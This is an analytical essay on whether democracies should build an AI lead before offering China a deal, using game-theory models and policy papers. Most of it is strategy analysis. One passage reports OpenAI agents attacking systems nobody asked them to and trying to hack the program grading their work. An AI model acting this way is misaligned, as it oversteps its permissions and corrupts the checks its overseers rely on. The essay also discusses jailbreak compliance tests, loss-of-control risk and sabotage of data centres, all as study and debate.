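# Building a Democratic Lead in AI and Then Offering China a Deal: How the Strategy Fares if China's Intentions Are Misjudged

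## What the strategy proposes and the two ways to misjudge China

The entente strategy is a proposal for a coalition of democracies, led by the United States, to build a clear lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and then offer its rivals, above all China, a share of the benefits if they stop competing. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave the strategy its best-known public statement in October 2024.

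The main alternative is an early agreement in which the two governments negotiate mutual limits on AI development before either has a decisive lead. A lead is decisive when the other side can neither catch up in time nor resist its use. Which course is wiser depends a good deal on what the Chinese leadership wants. If Beijing would accept limits today as long as Washington did too, building a lead first means years of dangerous and unnecessary racing. If Beijing intends to race whatever Washington does, an American pause for talks only gives it more time. American officials have to choose without knowing which is true. They also have to consider whether Beijing could believe an offer made only after it has lost the race.

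### The steps in Amodei's essay

The strategy takes up about one paragraph of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay mostly about what AI could do for health and poverty. Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy on its own, and he worries that it will give autocrats better propaganda and surveillance. He therefore argues that democracies need the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, both to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. The second aim concerns how the Chinese government treats its own citizens, and it makes the eventual offer harder to define.

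The coalition begins by securing its supply chain, mainly for compute, the computing power from advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Firms in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands already dominate production of the best chips and the machines that make them. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that he had also meant security at the AI laboratories.

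Next, the coalition scales quickly by buying more chips and training more capable models on them. At the same time, it uses export controls, which are government rules on what companies may sell abroad, to block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration had already imposed broad controls of this kind on China in October 2022, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026).

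Amodei gave ChinaTalk his reasons for doing both at once. A country can stay ahead by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and the more it speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. Export controls widen the gap without reducing that time. He said that with a two-year lead, the largest he thought feasible, the United States might spend six months making sure its own systems were safe and still be ahead.

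Once the coalition has the lead, it uses what Amodei calls the stick and the carrot. The stick is "robust military superiority", achieved with AI. The carrot is the benefits of AI, which the coalition offers to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy of promoting democracy. He compares this to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries join, the coalition's worst adversaries become isolated, until they are "better off taking the same bargain as the rest of the world". They would give up competing with the democracies, receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a superior foe. This bargain is the later offer, and the earlier steps serve to make refusing it unattractive.

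Amodei hopes that, if the strategy works, the democracies may turn a temporary lead into a durable one. He calls this result an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. He describes the strategy as his current guess and expects it to be very difficult.

The essay has little on how China might use the benefits, but Amodei gave examples to ChinaTalk. An American company could keep a powerful model on its own servers and rent access to Chinese users, who might use it to design cancer drugs or find more efficient ways to produce energy. The company would refuse requests about hydrogen bombs or the location of nuclear submarines. In the long run, he wanted some form of international governance, which he hoped the United States would negotiate from a position of strength. He thought a plan merely to crush adversaries would not even work.

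Renting separates medical uses from weapons, at least in theory. It also lets the American side cut off access. In the same interview, Amodei said he worried less about Chinese firms renting chips from Western cloud companies than about chip sales, because the owner could withdraw rented access instantly.

Amodei wrote in a footnote to the essay that "entente strategy" was the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research institute, with roughly the same plan. RAND does not appear to have published a paper with that title, and in 2026 Transformer still traced the idea to a RAND draft. RAND's later publications on national AI strategy take different approaches. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) surveyed existing strategy documents and set out six archetypal strategies because they saw few people working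 on a comprehensive one.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) warn against an all-out race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. They think a race driven by the belief that the first state to get there will have a lasting advantage would itself endanger American security, and they would rather make the country more resilient. If the RAND draft did work out an offer to China in detail, outsiders have not been able to examine it.

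### Aschenbrenner's deal and Anthropic's leverage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a harder-line version of the strategy four months before Amodei, in the essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will bring a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the survival of the free world is at stake.

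Aschenbrenner's strategy also ends with a deal, and he is clearer than Amodei about its timing. The United States would make its offer once it was clearly going to win. China would then have no better option than to negotiate, and the offer would give it a reason not to risk a last-minute attack on Western AI projects. Rivals would accept a nonproliferation regime and safety rules. In return, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a guarantee that the United States would not interfere in their affairs.

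Amodei's company, Anthropic, returned to the subject in May 2026 with a policy paper, *2028*. Its stated aim is for the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months in the most capable models. Anthropic wants governments to close gaps in export controls, such as smuggling and the use of data centres outside China, and to promote American AI abroad. It also wants them to stop distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

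Anthropic then describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the American lead is commanding and growing, and Chinese AI firms win few customers outside a narrow group of autocracies. The United States gains "significant leverage" to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that such a close race would push companies in both countries to release models without prudent safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

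Amodei's 2024 essay proposed offering China all the benefits of AI if it stopped competing. This grand bargain is largely absent from the 2026 version, in which Anthropic writes of achieving "favorable terms" with authoritarian states but doesn't specify what China would receive. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts now, where possible, though it expects them to go best when the United States is far ahead. The United States could use the leverage from such a lead for many purposes besides offering to share the benefits.

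### What the offer leaves open

None of the three versions contains terms that a Chinese negotiator could take back to Beijing. Amodei's wording is ambiguous on the point that would matter most there. The countries in his widening circle receive benefits in exchange for supporting the promotion of democracy. China is to take "the same bargain", but the rest of the sentence mentions only an end to competition. This could mean that the Communist Party stops competing in AI and stays in power, or that it agrees to promote democracy, which would replace it.

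The Party would dislike what Amodei hopes for next. He wants democracies to use superior AI to win the information war, possibly through channels that autocracies cannot block. He imagines an AI in everyone's pocket that coaches dissidents as skilfully as Srđa Popović, the activist who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, promises noninterference.

Corr (2025), an admirer of Amodei's strategy, fills its gaps with his own terms. In *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, he would make the benefits conditional on an end to Chinese aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. In his account, AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would eventually bring about democratic reforms. Corr, a friendly reader, took Amodei's essay for a plan to change China's form of government, and an official in Beijing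 could easily do the same.

The strategy is just as unclear about what China would have to stop doing. "Give up competing" might mean building no new frontier models, capping compute, or only ending military uses. Each would need its own inspections, and the proponents don't describe any.

On timing, Amodei says only that rivals would "eventually" reach the point of accepting. Aschenbrenner ties the offer to the moment when American victory is clear, which leaves Washington to judge when that is. Anthropic rejects the idea of such a moment and expects the contest to continue indefinitely. That may well be more realistic, but it leaves no natural date for making the offer. A coalition that is 12 months ahead can always decide to wait until it is 24 months ahead. If a two-year lead is the most that anyone can hope for, there is also little time to make the offer and get an answer.

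Neither Aschenbrenner nor Amodei says who would guarantee the deal. Aschenbrenner's model is the nuclear nonproliferation regime, which he says American military power ultimately underwrote. Under that model, the United States would be responsible for enforcing its own promise to China. Amodei stresses close cooperation between private AI companies and democratic governments, but does not say which of them would owe China its share or what would happen if a later government changed its mind.

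Some proponents run or invest in AI companies. Amodei leads Anthropic, and Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund shortly after his essays came out. According to Transformer, the fund reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy companies, chips and data centres. These interests are a good reason to check the proponents' premises, though their conclusions may still be right.

### The two errors

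The premise about China most needs checking. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the United States and China would by default race to build the technology as fast as they could. He was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation, though he thought it worth trying, and said only compelling evidence of a danger to every country might change the situation. He has since made proposals for slowing development. Tarun Chhabra (2025), who testified to the US Senate for Anthropic that December, was blunter, saying that the Chinese Communist Party seeks "run-the-table dominance" in technology rather than coexistence.

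Others start from a more hopeful view. In *Panda vs. Eagle*, Brakel (2024) argued that a cooperative strategy towards China would serve the American national interest much better than an adversarial one. Brakel is director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks.

Either camp could be wrong about China. The first error is to treat China as determined to race when it would have accepted mutual limits, and the second is to treat it as willing to accept limits when it was determined to race.

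| | Washington assumes that China is determined to race | Washington assumes that China would accept limits |
|---|---|---|
| **China would accept mutual limits** | **First error.** The coalition races for a lead, and both sides miss an early agreement. | Correct reading. The two sides can negotiate limits before either has a decisive lead. |
| **China is determined to race** | Correct reading. The coalition builds its lead against a rival that would have raced anyway. | **Second error.** The coalition holds back or relaxes its controls while China presses on. |

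Judging China's intentions correctly does not guarantee a good result. Two governments that both want limits may still fail to agree on how to verify them, and a coalition that rightly expects a race may still lose it or build AI that it cannot control. The table covers only Washington's mistakes, but Beijing also has to guess at American intentions and can make the same two mistakes.

The table treats China's intentions as fixed, but they probably are not. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this objection within weeks of Amodei's essay. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he argued that the West pursuing the entente strategy "virtually guarantees" that China will race too, and that both will then cut corners on safety. He takes "scaling quickly" to mean racing to build AGI, which he expects to arrive before anyone knows how to control it.

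Transformer's reporting includes a small example of how American policy might have such an effect. The Trump administration released its AI Action Plan in July 2025, a few days before a large AI conference opened in Shanghai. The plan's first line refers to a race for global dominance. At one meeting, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single remark, relayed by an American researcher who was there, and it isn't evidence of what China's leaders thought. But if the effect is real, officials in Washington would find the first error hard to notice, because American policy would help produce the racing they had assumed, and they would take that racing as proof that they had been right.

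Anthropic also believes that American conduct shapes Chinese behaviour, but it expects the opposite effect, with a large lead making Beijing more willing to cooperate. The two camps therefore disagree more about what would change China's intentions than about whether they can change.

The later offer depends on a kind of China that appears in neither row. A China that would accept mutual limits now does not need to fall behind first, and one that would refuse any limits, even from a hopeless position, would also refuse the later offer. The strategy works best against a leadership that rejects limits while it still has a chance of winning and accepts them once it has none. While the race is open, such a China belongs in the bottom row, because an early offer of limits would fail. Whether it would then take the later offer depends on how far behind it believes it is and whether it expects the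 coalition to keep its word.

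## The reasoning if China would have accepted limits earlier

The first error rests on the belief that China will race whatever the United States does. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, stated that belief in September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, thought that with the technology moving so fast, leaving a possible opening untested was more foolish than testing it.

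If Bessent is wrong, both countries go through years of avoidable danger. American racing may push a rival that was willing to accept limits into racing too, and an agreement may be harder to reach later than it would have been at the start.

The number of years at stake depends on what an agreement could achieve. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by AI Futures Project, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group, which writes detailed AI scenarios, offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes an advocate of a verified slowdown of this kind, who wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Governments would have that time to work on job losses, the concentration of power and how to control AI. Under the entente strategy, the time available for caution is at most the length of the lead.

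### A race that both sides lose

Tegmark opposes the entente because he predicts it would make China race, and because he thinks both sides would lose that race. In *The Hopium Wars*, he describes the race to AGI as a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, unlike an ordinary arms race, where the winner ends up better off than the loser.

Tegmark's argument depends on the premise that someone will build AGI before anyone knows how to control it or align it (give it goals compatible with human interests). It doesn't depend on when that happens. He points out that forecasters now expect AGI much sooner than they once did, while control has proved harder than many researchers expected. He thinks most alignment work trains models to avoid saying bad things rather than to avoid having bad goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language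 model with memory, software tools and other programs, and he considers research on controlling such hybrids extremely primitive. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish an actual plan.

If it is certain that nobody can control an AGI, China's intentions hardly matter, because building one would give no protection even against a rival determined to do the same. When a reader asked Tegmark what would make him support the entente strategy, he named no such circumstances. He replied that both governments should hold off on AGI out of self-interest, with or without an agreement, because neither gains by letting a company build something that would remove it from power. He proposes that each country allow "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control, and hold back AGI until its developers can give quantitative safety guarantees. The two governments would harmonise their national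 standards afterwards.

Readers found several problems with this. Defining tool AI as controllable assumes that people can control it, which is the hard part to show. It is easy to show for AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, but much harder for a general assistant. A government could also adopt strict standards for consumer products while secretly pursuing AGI for its armed forces. One reader thought warnings might even backfire, because officials who expect to study a dangerous system safely in a laboratory would want one before their enemies had it.

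The most serious objection is that leaders may accept some chance of losing control if they think the alternative is the other side taking over. Someone who considers permanent authoritarian rule much more likely than extinction might still choose to race. Tegmark answered that building AGI would be crazy even then, because without it today's nuclear deterrence would continue and neither country would have an incentive to try to conquer the other. This holds only if both countries refrain from building it, so what China would do still matters.

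Events since 2024 have made the premise look stronger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet, and he now wants developers to slow down. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments do, and he rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts, with hardly any argument, that good work will make AI turn out well.

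Tegmark's claim that every winner of the race loses holds only if AGI is almost certain to be uncontrollable, which nobody has shown. The case against racing rests on a much weaker assumption if China would have agreed to limits. Racing would then be a mistake even if it made a catastrophe only moderately more likely, because the extra risk would have achieved nothing.

### How the argument for racing undermines itself

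In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions behind the race and ask what follows from them, without taking a position on how likely a loss of control is. Advocates of a race assume that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman add that the advantage would have to come from a sudden jump in capability, since rivals could match gradual gains, and that it would have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

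On these assumptions, an American project would threaten China's survival, so China would have reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. Brakel also expects that a country nearing a decisive advantage would provoke pre-emptive military action.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

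- China might not understand what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress. They think this unlikely, because the project would need so much energy, so many chips and so many researchers.
- China might expect to win. That would require a very close race, with no time left over for safety.

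Espionage is a further difficulty because the American lead shrinks if Chinese spies can steal the research, and Beijing has more reason to attack if they can't.

The sudden jump would also leave little time to develop new methods of control, and losing control of a system able to defeat national armies would be especially dangerous. Even a controlled superintelligence would give whoever ran it, perhaps one company or part of the security services, a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

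Katzke and Futerman think an AI race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and races only if it expects the other to race. Many people instead describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with the following payoffs.

| | China holds back | China races |
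|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10 each | United States 0, China 2 |
| **United States races** | United States 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be Washington's estimate of the probability that China will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%, so racing makes sense only if Washington is nearly 90% sure that China will race.

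The same calculation applies to China, so American policy could push it into racing even if it was willing to accept limits. If American preparations convince Chinese leaders that the chance of American restraint is below 11%, they will race, although they would still prefer that nobody did.

The result depends on the payoffs, which are only illustrative. Someone who expects the winner to control its superintelligence and use it well might give the United States a payoff of 15 for racing alone. Racing would then be better for the United States whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which racing is rational. In it, the United States believes it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that there is a 20% chance China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United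 States considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build superintelligence. To change that decision, an agreement would have to lower the 20% estimate.

They think imperfect inspections could do this. Governments often refuse arms control because monitoring would reveal other military secrets. They argue that superintelligence should be easier to monitor than AI in general, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from a distance, and because no economy would yet depend on it. They consider political will the bigger obstacle.

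Their argument doesn't count against every attempt to stay ahead, since they say a country can pursue a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. It therefore applies less to Anthropic, which now describes the competition as a continuing contest with no finish line, than to Aschenbrenner, or to Amodei in 2024. In the 2024 versions of the strategy, the later offer relies on military superiority that China could not resist, and the prospect of that superiority would give Beijing a reason to act first.

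### What a large lead buys

Proponents can accept much of this and still want a lead. They think a close race makes everyone careless, and a large lead lets the front-runner slow down. Anthropic argues that if American companies are 12 to 24 months ahead, China will not reach their 2028 capabilities until 2029 or 2030, and democracies can use that time to set rules.

Anthropic also thinks it matters who arrives first. It notes that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test using a common jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards), a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, while American models complied with 8%. These figures are a good reason to worry about an unregulated Chinese laboratory taking the lead, but they are little help in predicting how the same laboratories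 would behave under an agreement their government had signed.

Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers use the time to work on alignment. He thinks a coordinated slowdown could provide this time without the United States losing its lead. But as Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, a critique of Amodei's essay, Amodei holds that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, since beyond that point Chinese projects could overtake them.

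Any time the coalition spends on caution shortens the lead it needs for bargaining. If it starts 12 months ahead and spends nine months on safety, it will be three months ahead when it makes its offer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is nowhere near that long. If so, even spending the whole lead on safety would not give the coalition enough time. An agreement with China could, because it would slow both countries.

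Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic about the American position. He estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI compute and thinks it might lose little or no speed overall by slowing down. If he is right, Washington has room to be careful and to find out whether China would accept limits, which weakens the case for postponing the offer.

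### Whether a deal gets harder to reach

Anthropic expects engagement with China to go best when democracies have a large lead. This is plausible if China is reluctant to accept limits, because falling behind makes racing less attractive to it. But if China was already willing, how the lead affects American willingness matters more.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, explain why the United States might become less willing to accept limits as its lead grows. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, while the opponent has all ten miles to run, may sensibly race. If both are at the starting line and can agree to cancel the race, they should. A truce looks better when the race is closer because each side has more reason to fear losing.

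They add that AI may have what theorists call momentum, meaning that each step ahead is worth more than the one before. If so, a country already ahead would have reason to race harder. A coalition that built a decisive lead in order to offer a deal might no longer want the deal once it had the lead.

China's position would change too. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it had little time left to act, and cites a 2025 report suggesting that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became durable. Beijing might also doubt that a much stronger coalition would keep its promises. And if the coalition discovered late in the race that it couldn't safely go further, it would have to ask China for restraint after spending years trying to outpace it.

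An agreement may also become harder to verify after years of racing. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their optimism about verification depends on superintelligence needing the very largest data centres. If companies learn to spread training across many sites, or to do it with far less compute, inspectors will find it harder to detect.

The same trend is a problem for early agreements meant to last. One of Tegmark's readers expected that, even if governments stopped all large projects now, better algorithms and hardware would within ten years make dangerous AI possible in small private data centres and then on ordinary personal computers. Governments would then have to monitor smaller and smaller machines. An early agreement could delay dangerous AI, but perhaps not indefinitely.

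### A worked example

Some invented numbers can show how much harm the first error could do and what that harm depends on. An agreement that both countries keep has a value of 100, continued rivalry has a value of 40, and a catastrophe, such as a loss of control or a war between great powers, has a value of 0. The risk of a catastrophe along the way is *r*, and the chance that the later offer succeeds is *q*.

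Even with an early agreement, something could go wrong. If *r* is 5%, the agreement is worth 0.95 × 100 = 95. The entente strategy involves a race, so let *r* be 20%. If the coalition gets through the race, it makes its offer. Success leads to a kept agreement and failure to continued rivalry. With *q* at 50%, the strategy is worth:

0.8 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40) = 56

The first error therefore costs 95 − 56 = 39. The cost changes a great deal with the chance that the offer succeeds.

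| Chance that the later offer succeeds (*q*) | Value of the entente strategy | Cost of the first error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 37 | about 58 |
| 50% | 56 | 39 |
| 90% | about 75 | about 20 |
| 100% | 80 | 15 |

Even when the offer is certain to succeed, the loss from the error is still 15 points, because the coalition ran an extra 15 percentage points of risk to reach an agreement it could have had at the start. The other 24 of the original 39 points come from doubt about whether the offer will succeed.

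The proponents' replies reduce the loss from the error but don't remove it. If the lead allows enough caution to make the entente strategy as safe as an early agreement, with *r* at 5%, and *q* is 50%, the strategy is worth 66.5 and the loss is 28.5. If *q* stays at 50% and the risk stays at 20%, but rivalry is worth 80 instead of 40 because it is much more comfortable for a coalition with a decisive lead, the loss is 23. With rivalry worth 40 again, even a risk-free entente strategy would need its offer to succeed about 92% of the time to match the early agreement.

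The example favors early agreement by assuming that two willing governments will reach a deal. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a shared danger doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who inspects military sites or who gets the gains. Access to American algorithms and time to catch up might persuade China to agree, but Washington would probably refuse both. If a deal preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as containment.

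Suppose, then, that early talks can fail, and that failure leaves the two countries in a rivalry with the same 20% risk and no later offer. Failure is then worth 0.8 × 40 = 32, and early talks would have to succeed about 38% of the time to be worth as much as the entente strategy. This is a pessimistic assumption, because after failed talks the coalition could still go back to building its lead, though it would have lost some time.

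## The reasoning if China was determined to race

If the Chinese leadership would refuse limits, or accept them and cheat, an early agreement would slow only the side that kept it. The entente strategy was designed for a rival like this. Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), eight months before he called for a slowdown, that stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". If one company held back, others would build the technology nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", because AI is worth so much to them and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt.

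Amodei therefore wants to slow the autocracies by denying them chips and the machines used to make them. This would give the democracies a buffer, so they could build powerful AI more carefully and still win comfortably. Laws and industry standards would restrain competition between companies at home.

Amodei thinks export controls can maintain the buffer for a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips. He expects that to be long enough, since powerful AI will probably arrive before China can mass-produce frontier chips.

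He has two main fears about losing the race. The first is that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would let an autocracy repress people without relying on humans to carry out its orders, some of whom now refuse. The second is that the leading country could use each generation of AI to build the next, so a country that fell behind might never catch up. On this view, an American pause that let China get ahead could be impossible to undo.

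Amodei's premise combines two claims. The first is that China would keep developing AI if the democracies stopped on their own. That could be true even if China would accept mutual limits, since nobody would have asked it for anything in return. The second is that nobody could persuade or compel China to stop, and only this claim describes a China determined to race. His main reason for the second claim is the lack of enforcement, which has as much to do with inspections as with China's intentions.

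### What the buffer buys

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leader six months ahead of a rival. Gan, an economist, takes several starting numbers from an AI Futures Project scenario and assumes others, so the results illustrate the argument but don't measure either country.

The rival in this model makes progress through its own research and by picking up the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the rival has less and less left to copy, and it slows down as it gets closer. Let *u* be the ratio of copied progress to the rival's own progress at the moment the leader stops. If the rival had been keeping pace until then, the time it needs to catch up, divided by the original lead, is:

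(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

If copying accounts for about four-fifths of the rival's progress, *u* is 3.9 and the ratio is 2, so a leader six months ahead could stop for 12 months before the rival caught up.

If the leader spends those 12 months on safety research, the probability of a catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. This assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because the winner can stop the other project. If the rival instead continues to the same level, as a China determined to race presumably would, the probability falls only from 99% to 94%. The lead would then do little for safety unless the coalition could make China stop, by force or through the later offer. Sharing safety research would also help, since the probability would drop from 94% to 47% if the rival adopted half of the leader's progress on safety.

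How the leader uses its time also matters. Gan tests a rule that slows development whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. The rule lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 65% when there is no rival, but raises the total risk from 80% to 97% when a rival is racing. The ceiling slows the leader most near the end, when its models are most dangerous, which gives the rival time to catch up and build dangerous models of its own.

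Amodei calls blocking China's access to chips perhaps the most important action. In Gan's model, two measures that stand in for chip controls extend the 12 months by only 1.3 to 1.5 months, while halving the rate at which the rival copies the leader adds 2.9 months. The comparison depends on how big a cut each policy could achieve, but it suggests that laboratory security and measures against distillation deserve as much attention as chips.

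American companies could also use up the buffer by racing each other. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, considers three laboratories moving from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months if they race, but would take 69 under a common rule that served their joint interests. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so Gan does not expect it to slow the race. However, the coalition couldn't adopt the 69-month pace, because a foreign rival would overtake it after about 14 months.

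### Lead size and risk-taking

In Gan's model, the rival follows a fixed path whatever the leader does. In other models, both sides decide how much risk to take. The best known, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so taking less care makes a team faster. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

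Every team values a disaster at 0 and its own success at 1. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the two teams. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader is ahead by Δ. The second team can win only by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, so the attempt is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The leader can afford to be careful up to the point where the two are equal:

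*s* = Δ / *e*

If the lead is at least as large as the enmity, the leader takes full precautions.

This supports the proponents' belief that a large lead allows caution, but enmity matters just as much. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.4, the leader's AI has a 50% chance of being safe. Increasing the lead to 0.3 would raise that to 75%, but if the measures that widened the lead also doubled enmity to 0.8, the chance would fall to 37.5%. Export controls and talk of military superiority could plausibly both widen the lead and increase enmity.

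Armstrong and his co-authors assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) also consider the danger from the side that is behind. In their model, either state can deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer, and both share the risk. A laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. A bitterly hostile laggard that is closer to the leader deploys the technology while still behind, without first making it safer. In that case, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up.

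For the entente strategy, this means that a moderate lead over a hostile China could be more dangerous than no lead. The coalition would have to get far enough ahead that Beijing no longer thought gambling was worthwhile, and it might pass through the most dangerous period before it got there.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a study with human players, gives some support to this. Players who were ahead tended to make fewer unsafe choices, while falling behind sustained the incentive to make them. Players were also more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so. This is weak evidence about governments, which have advisers and more time to decide.

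*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) finds that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead makes victory much more likely. States compete less when they discover that one is far ahead, but cut safety drastically to win when they discover they are close. Proponents of the strategy describe a very decisive race when they tell both governments that the first to build powerful AI may dominate the world. If they are right, a narrow lead is especially dangerous.

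A country that races while it is behind may still be willing to stop later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a risk of disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety, and suggests that the results might also apply to the United States and China. Racing is the stable outcome when the risk is low, the firms restrain themselves when it is high, and either can happen in between. But even when the firms restrain themselves, the one that is behind races until it catches up. If governments behave the same way, China will race for as long as a coalition keeps it behind, whether or not it would accept limits once it caught up.

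### Sabotage and preemption

A determined rival that can't win might still stop the leader from finishing, as Katzke and Futerman warned. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that China "would not sit idle" while the United States built superintelligence and prepared to dictate terms. China would also have reason to act if Beijing expected the Americans to lose control of it. The paper calls the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

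China could begin by spying on the project. Insiders or hackers might then quietly spoil training runs, much as the Stuxnet computer worm sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. If that failed, China could openly attack the computers that run a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, and then fire missiles at the data centre. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

They think defence would be very hard. Data centres above ground can't withstand hypersonic missiles, and building them underground could take three to five times as long. A buried site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff, and China might attack before it was finished.

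They mainly criticise a government crash programme to monopolise superintelligence, which goes further than Amodei's coalition of allies and private companies. The distinction may not reassure Beijing, because the 2024 version of the entente strategy also ends in military superiority over China.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) think tank, breaks the argument into three steps in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and gives each a probability.

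- There is about a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If so, there is about a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both happen, there is about a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The first two steps, which have a combined probability of 42%, would be enough to put the entente strategy in trouble. If China kept working during a six-month delay, the coalition would lose between a quarter and half of the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17% that China attacks and the United States presses on, which could turn a limited campaign of sabotage into a war. These estimates are one researcher's judgements, but even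 if they were halved, the risk of attack would be a serious drawback.

Delaney also sees reasons for China to hold back. American retaliation could be severe, and because AI improves gradually, there may never be an obvious moment to strike. China might also expect to stay close behind by stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Export controls would limit the gain from theft, though, because China would need many chips to benefit fully from a stolen model.

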